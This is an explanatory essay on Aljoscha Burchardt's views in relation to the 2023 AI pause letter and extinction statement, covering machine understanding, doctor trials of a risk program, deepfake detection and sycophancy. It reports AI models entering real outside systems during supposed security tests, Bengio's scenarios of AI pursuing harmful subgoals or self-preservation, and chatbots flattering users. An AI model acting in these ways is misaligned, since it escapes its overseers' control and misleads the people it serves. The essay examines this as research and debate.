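# Aljoscha Burchardt and the 2023 warnings about existential risk from AI

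## Burchardt and the two warnings of 2023

Aljoscha Burchardt is a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Berlin and often speaks publicly about AI. In the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, two American non-profits published warnings about where the technology might lead. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model. Such a model learns to continue a text by training on very large amounts of text, and its developers usually then train it further to answer requests. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

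Both warnings concern existential risk, though not to the same degree. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never regain the power to decide how they live would count. Mass unemployment or widespread false news would count only if the damage were both drastic and permanent.

### Burchardt's work

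Burchardt holds a doctorate in computational linguistics and has worked at DFKI for many years, according to Berlin Science Week's speaker page *Aljoscha Burchardt*. Much of his research has dealt with machine translation, particularly how to evaluate translations. The internationales literaturfestival berlin, in its profile *Aljoscha Burchardt*, credited him with co-developing an extensive framework for measuring translation quality. He appeared at the festival in 2019, when he managed DFKI's Speech and Language Technology Lab.

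DFKI's staff page *Dr. phil. Aljoscha Burchardt* lists three translation projects. One of them, QTLeap, started from an old hope in the field that differences between languages would cause far fewer problems for a program that works at the level of meaning. The page also lists a more recent medical project, PRIMA-AI, on how AI affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together after a kidney transplant. In 2025, Burchardt and twelve co-authors published a paper on fairness in medical AI.

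According to KI-Campus, a German learning platform for AI, Burchardt is a principal researcher and deputy spokesperson of DFKI in Berlin. He was also an expert member of the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, where members of parliament and outside specialists work out recommendations together. He made a series of short videos for KI-Campus, *ChatGPT – briefly explained*, on what the chatbot is and how it affects people's lives.

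He probably reaches his widest audience through *KI – und jetzt?* (2023), a weekly podcast that DFKI produces with the Berlin public broadcaster rbb. He hosts it with the journalist Nadia Kailouli. Each episode covers one use of AI, such as counting sea trout or planning a bakery's production, with a guest who studies or works with AI. In mid-June 2026 the podcast topped Apple's German chart for technology podcasts.

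### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and the press took it up a week later. The signatories argued that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and that leading AI companies acknowledged this. They said such technology needs careful planning, but that nobody was doing it and the laboratories were instead racing to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". OpenAI had itself written that independent review before the training of future systems might become important "at some point", and the signatories argued that this point had come.

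The letter expresses their fears in four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outsmart and replace them? And should they risk losing control of their civilization? Propaganda and job loss are social harms that systems already on the market could cause, and to some extent had caused. Replacement and loss of control are existential risks in the sense above. The letter presents these concerns together without ranking them, and its main text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". "Existential risk" does appear in the names of some signatories' organisations, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and in the titles of works cited in the notes. The notes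 cite works from different perspectives, with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others that criticises ever larger language models, listed directly above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The demands are fairly detailed for an open letter:

- All laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors"; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium.
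- Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them. A system that follows the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".
- Developers should work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

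The signatories called for a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models, but said they did not want to stop AI development in general. They wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate and transparent. They cited four precedents for society holding back a technology: human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

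The letter contains no measure of what makes one system "more powerful" than another, so a laboratory could have argued about whether the pause applied to it. It also contains no method of verification, no account of how people would come to lose control of their civilization, and no estimate of how likely that is. A reader who doubted the danger would have had to go to the cited books and papers for the argument.

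Support grew quickly. The letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). By 3 April it had about 3,000, according to *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (TUM, 2023), the Technical University of Munich's interview with Urs Gasser, a governance scholar critical of the letter. The institute's own count on 5 May was 27,565, and Michigan Public (2023) reported more than 30,000 on 30 May. Besides Musk and Wozniak, prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

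### The extinction statement

The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a preamble, the organisation explained that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement was meant to make this easier. It was also meant to create "common knowledge" by showing people who took these risks seriously how many others did too.

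The statement was so short that it left out most of the detail. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, noted that it had nothing on what the risks were, how severe they might be, how to reduce them or who should do so. Fortune (2023) contrasted it with the March letter, noting that the new text set no specific goals apart from fostering discussion. People who wanted a moratorium could sign it alongside people who wanted a little more money for safety research.

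The statement gives no mechanism, but DW reported that shortly before publishing it, the Center for AI Safety had discussed four ways Bengio thought an AI might come to act against humanity's interests. A malicious person might order it to. Its designers might specify a goal badly, so that it pursues something they did not intend. An AI with a broad goal might set itself intermediate goals that help it succeed but do people too much harm. In the longer term, something like evolutionary pressure might favour AIs that act selfishly to secure their own survival. The last three do not require a malicious person, but depend on a system that pursues goals in the real world. Bengio thought AIs should be able to do this before long, and he recommended forbidding it for the time being.

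The sentence does not mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does. The organisation called it "crucial" to address the damage that AI was already doing around the world. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked industry and governments to "also seriously confront" the possibility that future systems threaten human existence. The organisers therefore did not ask anyone to choose between present and future risks, but critics of the warnings doubted that a headline about extinction would leave room for attention to present harms.

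Goudarzi (2023), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. This was a small fraction of the number who signed the letter, but the Center for AI Safety had confirmed each of them by email or personal contact. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, were listed first and second, followed by the heads of the three leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

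The two groups overlap only partly. Bengio and Russell signed both texts, while Hinton told CNN in May that he had not signed the letter. None of the three laboratory heads is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute printed with the letter, which is unsurprising, since a pause would have stopped work in their own companies. The statement committed them to nothing so concrete, and an executive could evidently sign it and still object to a particular regulation. DW recalled that Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, before partly withdrawing the threat.

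### Burchardt's public record on the warnings

No comment by Burchardt on the pause letter or the extinction statement has been found. He is not among the prominent signatories of either, though he could still be one of the tens of thousands of people who signed the letter. He could also have commented on live radio without the remark being recorded in print.

Two of Burchardt's broadcast interviews are close to the warnings in time or subject. In one, he talked to Deutsche Welle about ChatGPT and jobs. Digital Rosh's *Could ChatGPT Chatbot Replace Human Jobs?*, a notice of the programme, is undated but mentions coverage of Microsoft's intention to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft confirmed a large new investment in January 2023, so the interview probably took place about two months before the letter and cannot count as a response to it. One of the letter's four questions is also about the jobs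 that such systems might replace. The notice includes the questions for Burchardt but not his answers.

The other is an interview with the national radio station Deutschlandfunk, titled "Europaparlament beschließt KI-Gesetz" ("European Parliament adopts AI law"). Burchardt linked to it in the slides of a talk in Berlin on 27 June 2024, *Ethische KI in einer unmoralischen Welt?* (2024), or "Ethical AI in an immoral world?". The link is undated, and the title fits two votes. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act, which opened negotiations with the Commission and the member states, as the industry association Bitkom (2023) explained that day. The final vote followed on 13 March 2024 and prompted *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024), a press statement from the KI Bundesverband, a network of German AI entrepreneurs. "Adopts" suits the final vote better,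 and that vote was the more recent one when Burchardt gave his talk, but the headline may have used the word loosely. The date matters somewhat because an interviewer would have had more reason to bring up the extinction statement in June 2023, when it was two weeks old, than in March 2024.

The text of the slides mentions neither warning. The talk dealt with the habit of ascribing decisions and mistakes to machines, the AI Act, bias and deepfakes, and how a program's advice affects a doctor's sense of responsibility. Six weeks earlier, in an introductory lecture for a media company, *KI, ML, LLM* (2024), he explained how language models work and what an office can do with them. Those slides don't mention a pause or extinction either. Both talks were for business audiences a year after the warnings, so the omission is unsurprising and is only weak evidence of his opinion.

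Ten episodes of the podcast from between November 2023 and March 2024 deal with subjects such as psychotherapy, criminal prosecution, art, factory work and the language of animals, and none has either warning as its theme. The one small hint is in the notes to the episode of 23 November 2023, on police use of AI against child abuse, which link to a Max Planck Society item about researchers who examined an "apocalypse through AI". The link appears under "What the KI?!", the podcast's slot for the absurd or entertaining sides of AI, next to Burchardt's recommendation of an introduction to science fiction. The item concerned the control of superintelligent machines in general and did not refer to the letter or the statement. The notes do not show who chose it or what the hosts said about it, so its placement does not establish that they were mocking the subject.

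Georg Rehm (2023), a colleague of Burchardt's at DFKI, told a mailing list of web developers in late March that the letter was "nothing but hype". Nothing in the record shows that Burchardt agreed.

Burchardt has, however, spoken at length about matters that the two warnings take for granted. The fear of losing control to "nonhuman minds" assumes that a machine can have something like a mind, or at least goals of its own, and the call for a global priority depends on a view of which dangers deserve attention first. He has publicly stated his views on machine understanding, on who is responsible for a decision that a program has prepared, and on the harms that AI already causes.

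## Machine understanding and human responsibility

### Acting without knowing why

Burchardt explained his view of machine understanding in an interview with Julia Ebert, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin published. He said he would be tempted to call a system intelligent only if it combined several abilities, including understanding language, sensing its surroundings, planning and learning. In his view, the machines of the time acted intelligently but were still a huge step away from being intelligent.

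Burchardt gave several examples. A translation engine does not know why it should translate a word differently in different contexts; it "simply does it". An image search can label a flower but cannot describe its smell. An autonomous car stops for an obstacle, and it makes no difference to the car whether the obstacle is a child or a plastic bag. The gaps differ slightly. The translation engine has no reasons for its output, the image search knows nothing outside its task, and the car does not know what is at stake.

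Burchardt used the example of skin cancer screening to explain why he thought it important to have a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or makes the decision that a machine prepares. A program trained on thousands of birthmarks can give a dermatologist a score but cannot explain it. He hoped that the next generation of programs would point to the colour or shape behind a score, though he thought even this would fall far short of a medical explanation. The human is important because a dermatologist can combine the score with everything else known about the patient.

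Burchardt did not say that machines could never know what they are doing in the way people do, but he had "not the faintest idea how we will ever get there". He was convinced, however, that machines cannot be creative in the way artists are.

The interview appeared more than four years before ChatGPT, but Burchardt's lecture slides of May 2024 suggest that his view had changed little. He defined AI systems as systems that seem intelligent and have some freedom in how they solve a task. He described language technology, including neural networks, as shallow processing on the surface of words, with very little knowledge of the world. Three phrases on the slides illustrate what a deeper treatment of meaning has to handle. A red elephant is both red and an elephant, a small elephant is small only by the standards of elephants, and an alleged elephant may not be an elephant. Computational linguists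 once hoped to build such distinctions into their programs. The neural networks that overtook this approach learn from which words occur together, and Burchardt said they offer great flexibility but little control or traceability.

### Attribution and the chainsaw

If machines do not understand, much everyday talk about them is misleading. Burchardt uses the term *Zuschreibung* (attribution) for the habit of ascribing understanding, intention or responsibility to a machine. In his slides of June 2024, he illustrated it with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions, and some users confided in it as though it understood them. Burchardt then listed phrases that make the same attribution today, such as "the system decides", "the system overlooks" and "ChatGPT made a mistake". He noted that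 the first has a counterpart in the EU's data protection regulation, which has rules on "automated decisions".

The May slides advise against saying that ChatGPT made a mistake unless its text is implausible, because ChatGPT is neither an oracle nor a truth machine. The reasoning seems to be that a language model is built to produce plausible text, so it is working as built when it produces a plausible falsehood, and the mistake lies with whoever relied on it for facts. Burchardt still sometimes compares ChatGPT to a person. According to Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site, he told a newspaper that it sometimes answers like a "precocious child". This comparison describes how the answers sound and does not blame the program.

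One slide in the June talk contains only the question "Ethical use of chainsaws?" It was probably meant to sound odd, since people judge what someone does with a chainsaw, not whether the saw is ethical. The slides that follow support this reading. They define ethics as the study of morality and warn that the English "ethical" usually corresponds to the German *moralisch*, so talk of "ethical AI" easily turns into talk of a machine with morals.

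The chainsaw comparison works well for deciding who must answer for the harm, but less well for control. A chainsaw does nothing until someone picks it up, and that person can see what it is about to cut. An AI system, by Burchardt's own definition, has some freedom in how it solves its task, and its user may be unable to trace how it reached a result.

Both sets of slides also contain two claims that look like a book's theses put up for discussion. The first is that a human being is a highly complex biochemical algorithm, with no fundamental difference between human and machine. The second, at the end under "Food for thought", is that people suffer even more than algorithms from bad data and faulty programming. Both claims appear with a picture, apparently a book cover, credited to an online shop. They would contradict the 2018 interview if they were Burchardt's own.

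### Does danger require understanding?

It is tempting to go from Burchardt's distinction to a dismissal of the 2023 warnings. The argument would run like this:

1. Machines do not understand what they do.
2. Only something that understands what it does could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.
3. So machines pose no existential risk.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which defenders of the warnings reject. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with a badly chosen goal could do immense damage whether or not it understands anything. Three of the four dangers that Bengio described in 2023 take this form. In the other, a malicious person gives the order, so a human can supply any understanding that a catastrophe requires. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues had already separated the two questions in 2015. Their German discussion paper on the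 opportunities and risks of AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, dealt with superintelligence and artificial consciousness under separate headings.

On a small scale, Burchardt's own examples count against the premise. He told Ebert about an autonomous car that steers the wrong way because light or leaves have confused its camera. Such a car can kill someone even though it understands nothing. He also described an insurer's program that had learnt to decide more or less by postcode, and concluded that problematic machine decisions need human control.

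A defender of the premise could reply that extinction is different. A car can kill by accident, but destroying humanity would presumably take a long series of steps against people who resist, and a system without the common sense of a four-year-old would fail at some ordinary obstacle along the way. This is a reasonable argument, but it uses "understanding" in a practical sense, as the ability to cope with new situations, foresee consequences and anticipate what people will do. In this sense, the second premise is plausible, but the first is an empirical claim about the systems of a particular year and may stop being true. If "understanding" means knowing things as a human does, with experience and a sense of what matters, the first premise may hold for a very long time, but it is hard to see why a catastrophe would require such understanding. The argument needs a single sense of the word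 that makes both premises true, and neither of these is adequate.

Even if the pause letter's phrase "nonhuman minds" misleadingly attributes minds to machines, replacing it with "systems" would not settle whether people could lose control of those systems.

No source has turned up in which Burchardt argues that AI poses no existential risk because it lacks understanding. In the 2018 interview, he concluded from this lack of understanding that human control was needed, and existential risk did not come up. He does not make the argument in his most recent statements either. In JLU Gießen's *KI, Gestaltung und Diskurskultur* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he was to give on 30 November 2026, he again compares human and machine learning. But he is mainly concerned there with how quickly AI is becoming the "operating system" of public and private life, and whether people are prepared to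 shape it according to their values.

### The proofs of November 2026

Since 2018 it has become much harder, at least in mathematics, to deny that machines understand in the practical sense. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. As the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers with n rows. Their formulas differ only in that half the determinant's terms have minus signs. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in n, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot.

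Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives the same form of bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial in n grows only like exp(c·log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, though they remain far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses. Both proofs have a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson considers this a higher standard of certainty than journals normally require.

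The translation engine of 2018 could not give reasons for its output. A proof consists of reasons, and these proofs passed the strictest checking available. So "it cannot say why" is no longer a fair description of AI in general. The proofs do not settle whether the systems know what a permanent is as Valiant does, since Lean checks whether an argument is valid, not whether anyone understood it. They also have no bearing on the example of children and plastic bags. Someone who holds Burchardt's 2018 position can therefore accept both proofs and still deny that the machines understand. But the proofs weaken the case for dismissing existential risk. If a system can solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than four decades without understanding it, then a lack of understanding does not limit such systems to simple tasks.

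Aaronson's post also gives an example of what people still do in such work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had just published a fast algorithm for a classic problem about networks, and they credited its main ideas entirely to an AI model. They verified the argument, then simplified it. They were experts with time to check, and the argument was of a kind that is either valid or not, whereas a doctor reading a program's risk estimate has neither the time nor an argument that can be checked in that way.

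### Doctors with and without the program

Burchardt's 2024 slides summarise an experiment on this situation, which he helped write up. Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues (2022, *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for detection of patients*) tested a program that estimates a kidney transplant patient's risk of organ rejection or organ failure within the next 90 days. The program used the routine records of 1,516 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. It combined many small decision trees, a much simpler technique than a large language model.

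Eight doctors took part, four in specialist training and four fully qualified. Each judged 15 cases from the patients' records alone, then 15 cases of other patients with the program's advice on a dashboard. The dashboard showed a risk score, a traffic light and the factors that had contributed most. The researchers scored the forecasts by the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the problem had received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

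| | Rejection, without advice | Rejection, with advice | Organ failure, without advice | Organ failure, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Senior doctors | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| All eight doctors | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On its own, the program scored 0.75 for rejection and 0.94 for organ failure. With its advice, the junior doctors improved, but the senior doctors got worse and did no better than chance on rejection. Burchardt put the senior doctors' decline on his slide with an exclamation mark.

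The evidence is rather weak for a claim made with an exclamation mark. The juniors' gain on rejection misses the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.075), and Roller and colleagues report no such test for the seniors' decline. Each group of four judged 60 cases per round. Only 25 of the 120 test cases ended in rejection, so a group would have seen about a dozen rejections per round, in different patients each time, and a few hard cases could have changed the scores considerably. It is also unclear whether the seniors did worse because they followed the program, since only the juniors' estimates moved significantly towards the program's. Roller and colleagues suggest that the juniors may have been more open to new technology and the seniors more confident in their own opinion, but they leave the explanation open.

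The doctors identified 12 of the 25 rejections without the program's advice, but only 8 with it. The program alone identified 14, partly in other patients, so pooling its list with the doctors' unaided list would have caught 19. About two in three of the pooled warnings would have been false alarms. Still, the two lists together contained useful information that the doctors left unused when they had the advice. In 2018 Burchardt had worried that people lose confidence in a machine after one stupid mistake, as he had seen translators do. The experiment suggests that some users also rely too much on a machine's advice, while others get little from it.

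This was a small test of an early program at one hospital, so it doesn't show how well doctors would do with the systems of 2026. It does show that involving a person doesn't guarantee a better decision, and that a lot depends on how the person is given the advice. A later trial uses a different arrangement. Under its protocol, *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care*, doctors who see a high risk score should tell the patient about it and discuss what treatment the patient would want if the organ failed.

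### Who answers for the decision

After the experiment, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, again including Burchardt, interviewed 14 doctors who had tried the program (*Nothing works without the doctor*, 2022). The doctors agreed that responsibility lies with the attending physician, but some spoke of the program as a kind of colleague, and one said it was "as if someone sits beside one". Evidently, even people who know they are dealing with a program easily attribute human qualities to it. Another doctor worried that young colleagues would fall back on the program and never develop an instinct of their own.

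Burchardt's slides quote further interviews with patients and doctors. One patient thought that a doctor keeps the legal responsibility but probably hands the felt responsibility to the program. A doctor described the fatigue of repeatedly having to decide for or against the computer's recommendations. Another patient said that AI is an object and cannot bear responsibility, so in the end the doctor is always the guilty one. The slide's heading describes the worry as the danger of reducing the doctor to a *Haftungsknecht*, roughly a "liability servant".

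A doctor who follows the program's advice and turns out to be wrong has still signed the decision, while one who wrongly overrides it has to explain why, which gets harder the better the program scores. Roller and colleagues foresaw that the burden of proof might shift in this way to doctors who depart from a recommendation. Doctors would then be liable in both cases while having less and less real influence on the outcome. Brandt, Fritz and colleagues suggest in *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics* that product liability could make developers bear more of this legal burden, which would be fairer to doctors but would not restore their judgement.

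The doctors in the experiment saw the program's advice before it could have any effect. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, its Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time without human intervention, and entered real outside systems during what were meant to be simulated security tests. Much of this was human error. The test instructions said there was no internet access, a misconfiguration had left it open, and nobody had specified which systems were off limits. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that this was too generous to the models, which had explained away considerable evidence in their reasoning that their surroundings were real. It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. If one thinks of the models as chainsaws,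 responsibility lies with the people who set up and ran the tests, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But fixing the configuration would not remove the models' tendency to disregard such evidence. Nobody chose that tendency, Anthropic found no single cause for it in training, and its checks before release had not revealed how severe it was. A model cannot be sued or punished, so responsibility for the tendency can only fall on the company that trained it. Human responsibility then has to cover both the decisions people make or approve and how a system behaves when their precautions fail, even if they could not have predicted the particular failure.

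## Present harms and the distraction argument

Most of the harms that Burchardt discusses and studies come from programs that work more or less as built, rather than from systems that escape human control.

### An insurer's shortcut

In the 2018 interview, Burchardt told Ebert about a large insurance company that wanted a program to decide who should get a policy. The company trained an algorithm on its employees' past decisions, describing people by hundreds of features, such as their income, living conditions and other insurance. The algorithm learnt to reproduce these decisions quite well, but when the company later checked how, it found that the algorithm was using only the applicant's location. People from rich neighbourhoods were likely to get a policy, and people from poor ones tended to be refused.

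This can happen even if the programmers are not prejudiced. Training rewards the algorithm for matching past decisions, whatever the reasons behind them. Income and living conditions vary with neighbourhood, so location can serve as a proxy for much of the other information about an applicant. In an invented example, employees accepted 450 of 500 applicants from a rich district and 100 of 500 from a poor one. An algorithm that accepts everyone from the rich district and nobody from the poor one agrees with the employees in 850 of 1,000 cases. It is 85% accurate, but all 100 people it wrongly refuses live in the poor district.

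Burchardt hoped that humans would control individual decisions and that machines would be able to explain them, so that people could judge whether the reasons were good. In this case, explanations would probably have helped more than human control. An employee who reviews a single refusal of an applicant from a poor district may well find it plausible, particularly because the algorithm had copied employees' decisions. The pattern is visible only across many decisions, and the company found it by examining the algorithm as a whole.

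Burchardt heard the story from someone at the company, which he did not name. He did not tell Ebert whether the algorithm ever made decisions about real customers. The story illustrates how a model can go wrong, but it is not a documented case of discrimination.

In the same interview he mentioned a chatbot that had picked up Nazi jargon from malicious users. He thought data scientists were responsible for collecting balanced and neutral data. That is good advice for the chatbot, but it is harder to follow at the insurer, whose data may have accurately recorded its employees' decisions. To balance the data, someone would have had to judge which of those decisions were wrong.

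### Chatbots that agree with their users

Burchardt's research on language models deals with a different harm. In *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers* (2024), Jan Nehring, Burchardt and colleagues gave opinionated statements to five chatbots and marked whether each answer agreed or disagreed. All five tended to agree, some much more than others. The title borrows a common criticism of social media, that users mostly encounter opinions they already hold.

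A chatbot may agree with an opinion because the opinion is reasonable, so a count of agreements is less telling than whether its answers change with the person asking. Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues came closer to testing this in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (2024), a second paper that Burchardt co-wrote. They gave chatbots biographical information in German about politicians and voters, and found that the answers became sycophantic and reinforced existing political biases. Personas of some parties, such as the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, had a stronger influence than others. Both papers studied what chatbots write, not whether it changes anyone's politics, and the chatbots of 2024 are several generations old.

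The tendency outlasted them, however. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 newer models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human respondents did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, which gives a company that wants satisfied users little reason to remove the flattery.

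### Faked recordings

DFKI was about to start work on part of the problem of propaganda and untruth when the pause letter warned of it. DFKI's *news-polygraph* describes an alliance of ten companies, broadcasters and research institutions that set out to help journalists check texts, images, audio and video for signs of manipulation. Tim Polzehl led DFKI's part, so the project is evidence of the institute's work, not of Burchardt's own research. Deutsche Welle tested the tools for slow investigations, and rbb, the broadcaster behind Burchardt's podcast, tested them for daily news.

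The project ran from 1 May 2023 to 30 April 2026. *Abschlussbericht* (Das, El Kheir and Polzehl, 2026), the final report on DFKI's part, concentrates on faked voices and measures detectors by their equal error rate. A detector scores each recording, and recordings that score above a chosen threshold count as fake. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing would give 50%.

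An established detector had an equal error rate of 43%, barely better than guessing, on deepfakes collected from the internet, the hardest of their speech test sets. One of DFKI's methods reduced this to 20%, and another, which combines two kinds of information about the sound, reduced it to 6%. That is a large improvement, but a detector with a 6% error rate would still give many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 recordings that reach a newsroom are fake, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 60 real recordings, so roughly six in seven of its warnings would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fakes.

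Other results were weaker. Error rates were still 23 to 24% when a forger had replaced only part of a sentence. Detectors worked better for European languages than for African and Asian ones, which Das and colleagues attribute mainly to unbalanced training data. They also found that the methods they tried for recognising machine-written documents were too imprecise for journalists, because human and machine writing overlap too much, so they turned to checking individual claims and sources. Journalists at both broadcasters tested the finished tools, and the pilots showed that journalists need calibrated confidence scores and warnings about likely errors, not just a verdict of real or fake.

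Even a perfect detector would not prevent all the harm. In DFKI's *Targeting deepfakes* (2024), Polzehl cited a study in which AI-generated material still influenced people after it had been labelled as such. His colleague Vera Schmitt thought no AI would ever be able to recognise everything.

A successor project, coordinated by DFKI, began in May 2026 and will run until February 2029. DW's *Fake-o-Meter* describes a planned chatbot with which people can discuss dubious claims, including the arguments of a "weird uncle", and which is meant to adapt to the user's conversational style. Given what Burchardt and his co-authors found in 2024, its developers will have to make sure that it adapts only its style and does not start agreeing with dubious claims, since that would make it worse than having no fact-checking chatbot.

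### The Giessen lecture

Burchardt's lecture at the University of Giessen on 30 November 2026 had a broader agenda. Its subtitle, *Zu Risiken und Nebenwirkungen fragen Sie …* ("For risks and side effects, ask …"), comes from the warning that ends German advertisements for medicines. In the university's announcement, he says that shaping AI according to people's values would mean that people are happy, democracy is lively, education turns out good people and science helps to answer the urgent questions of the time. He lists the economy last, as the means to pay for the rest. He planned to move from abstract questions to concrete ones and end with how people want to work, with or without AI, and what matters to them about being human.

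The university promised a livestream and a later recording on YouTube, but neither a recording nor a report of the lecture had turned up by 5 December. The announcement does not mention extinction, but it is a short text meant to attract an audience, so the omission is not evidence that Burchardt rejects the risk.

### The distraction argument

Many critics of the extinction warnings start from harms like these. *Nature* urged its readers in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch argued along similar lines that year. The distraction argument can be put like this:

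1. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings of extinction use up some of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they would have got without the warnings.
4. What is lost on present harms outweighs anything gained on extinction, so the warnings are a net loss.

Attention is limited, but the amount that people give to AI is not fixed, since a dramatic warning can draw attention from other subjects, such as taxes or football. If the warning draws more attention to AI than it takes up itself, present harms may get more attention than before. The claim that they get less therefore does not follow from the first two premises and needs its own evidence.

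The claim of a net loss depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten would accept considerable neglect of other problems for a modest reduction in that risk, while someone who considers it negligible would accept none. The distraction argument therefore has to assume that the risk is small, or at least that the warnings do little to reduce it. It also differs from Rehm's charge that the pause letter was hype, because a warning can distract without being exaggerated, and vice versa.

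Burchardt is not on record as making the distraction argument. His choice of subjects is consistent with believing it, but equally consistent with being a computational linguist who works on what he knows.

### What the headlines did to survey respondents

The best direct test of the argument concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines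 in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised the capability rating for existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The ratings of present harms matter more for the distraction argument. The table shows how these ratings differed between people who had read the existential headlines and the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

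| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

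Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the impact rating, is in the direction the distraction argument predicts and just misses significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall. Participants in that experiment in general considered present harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

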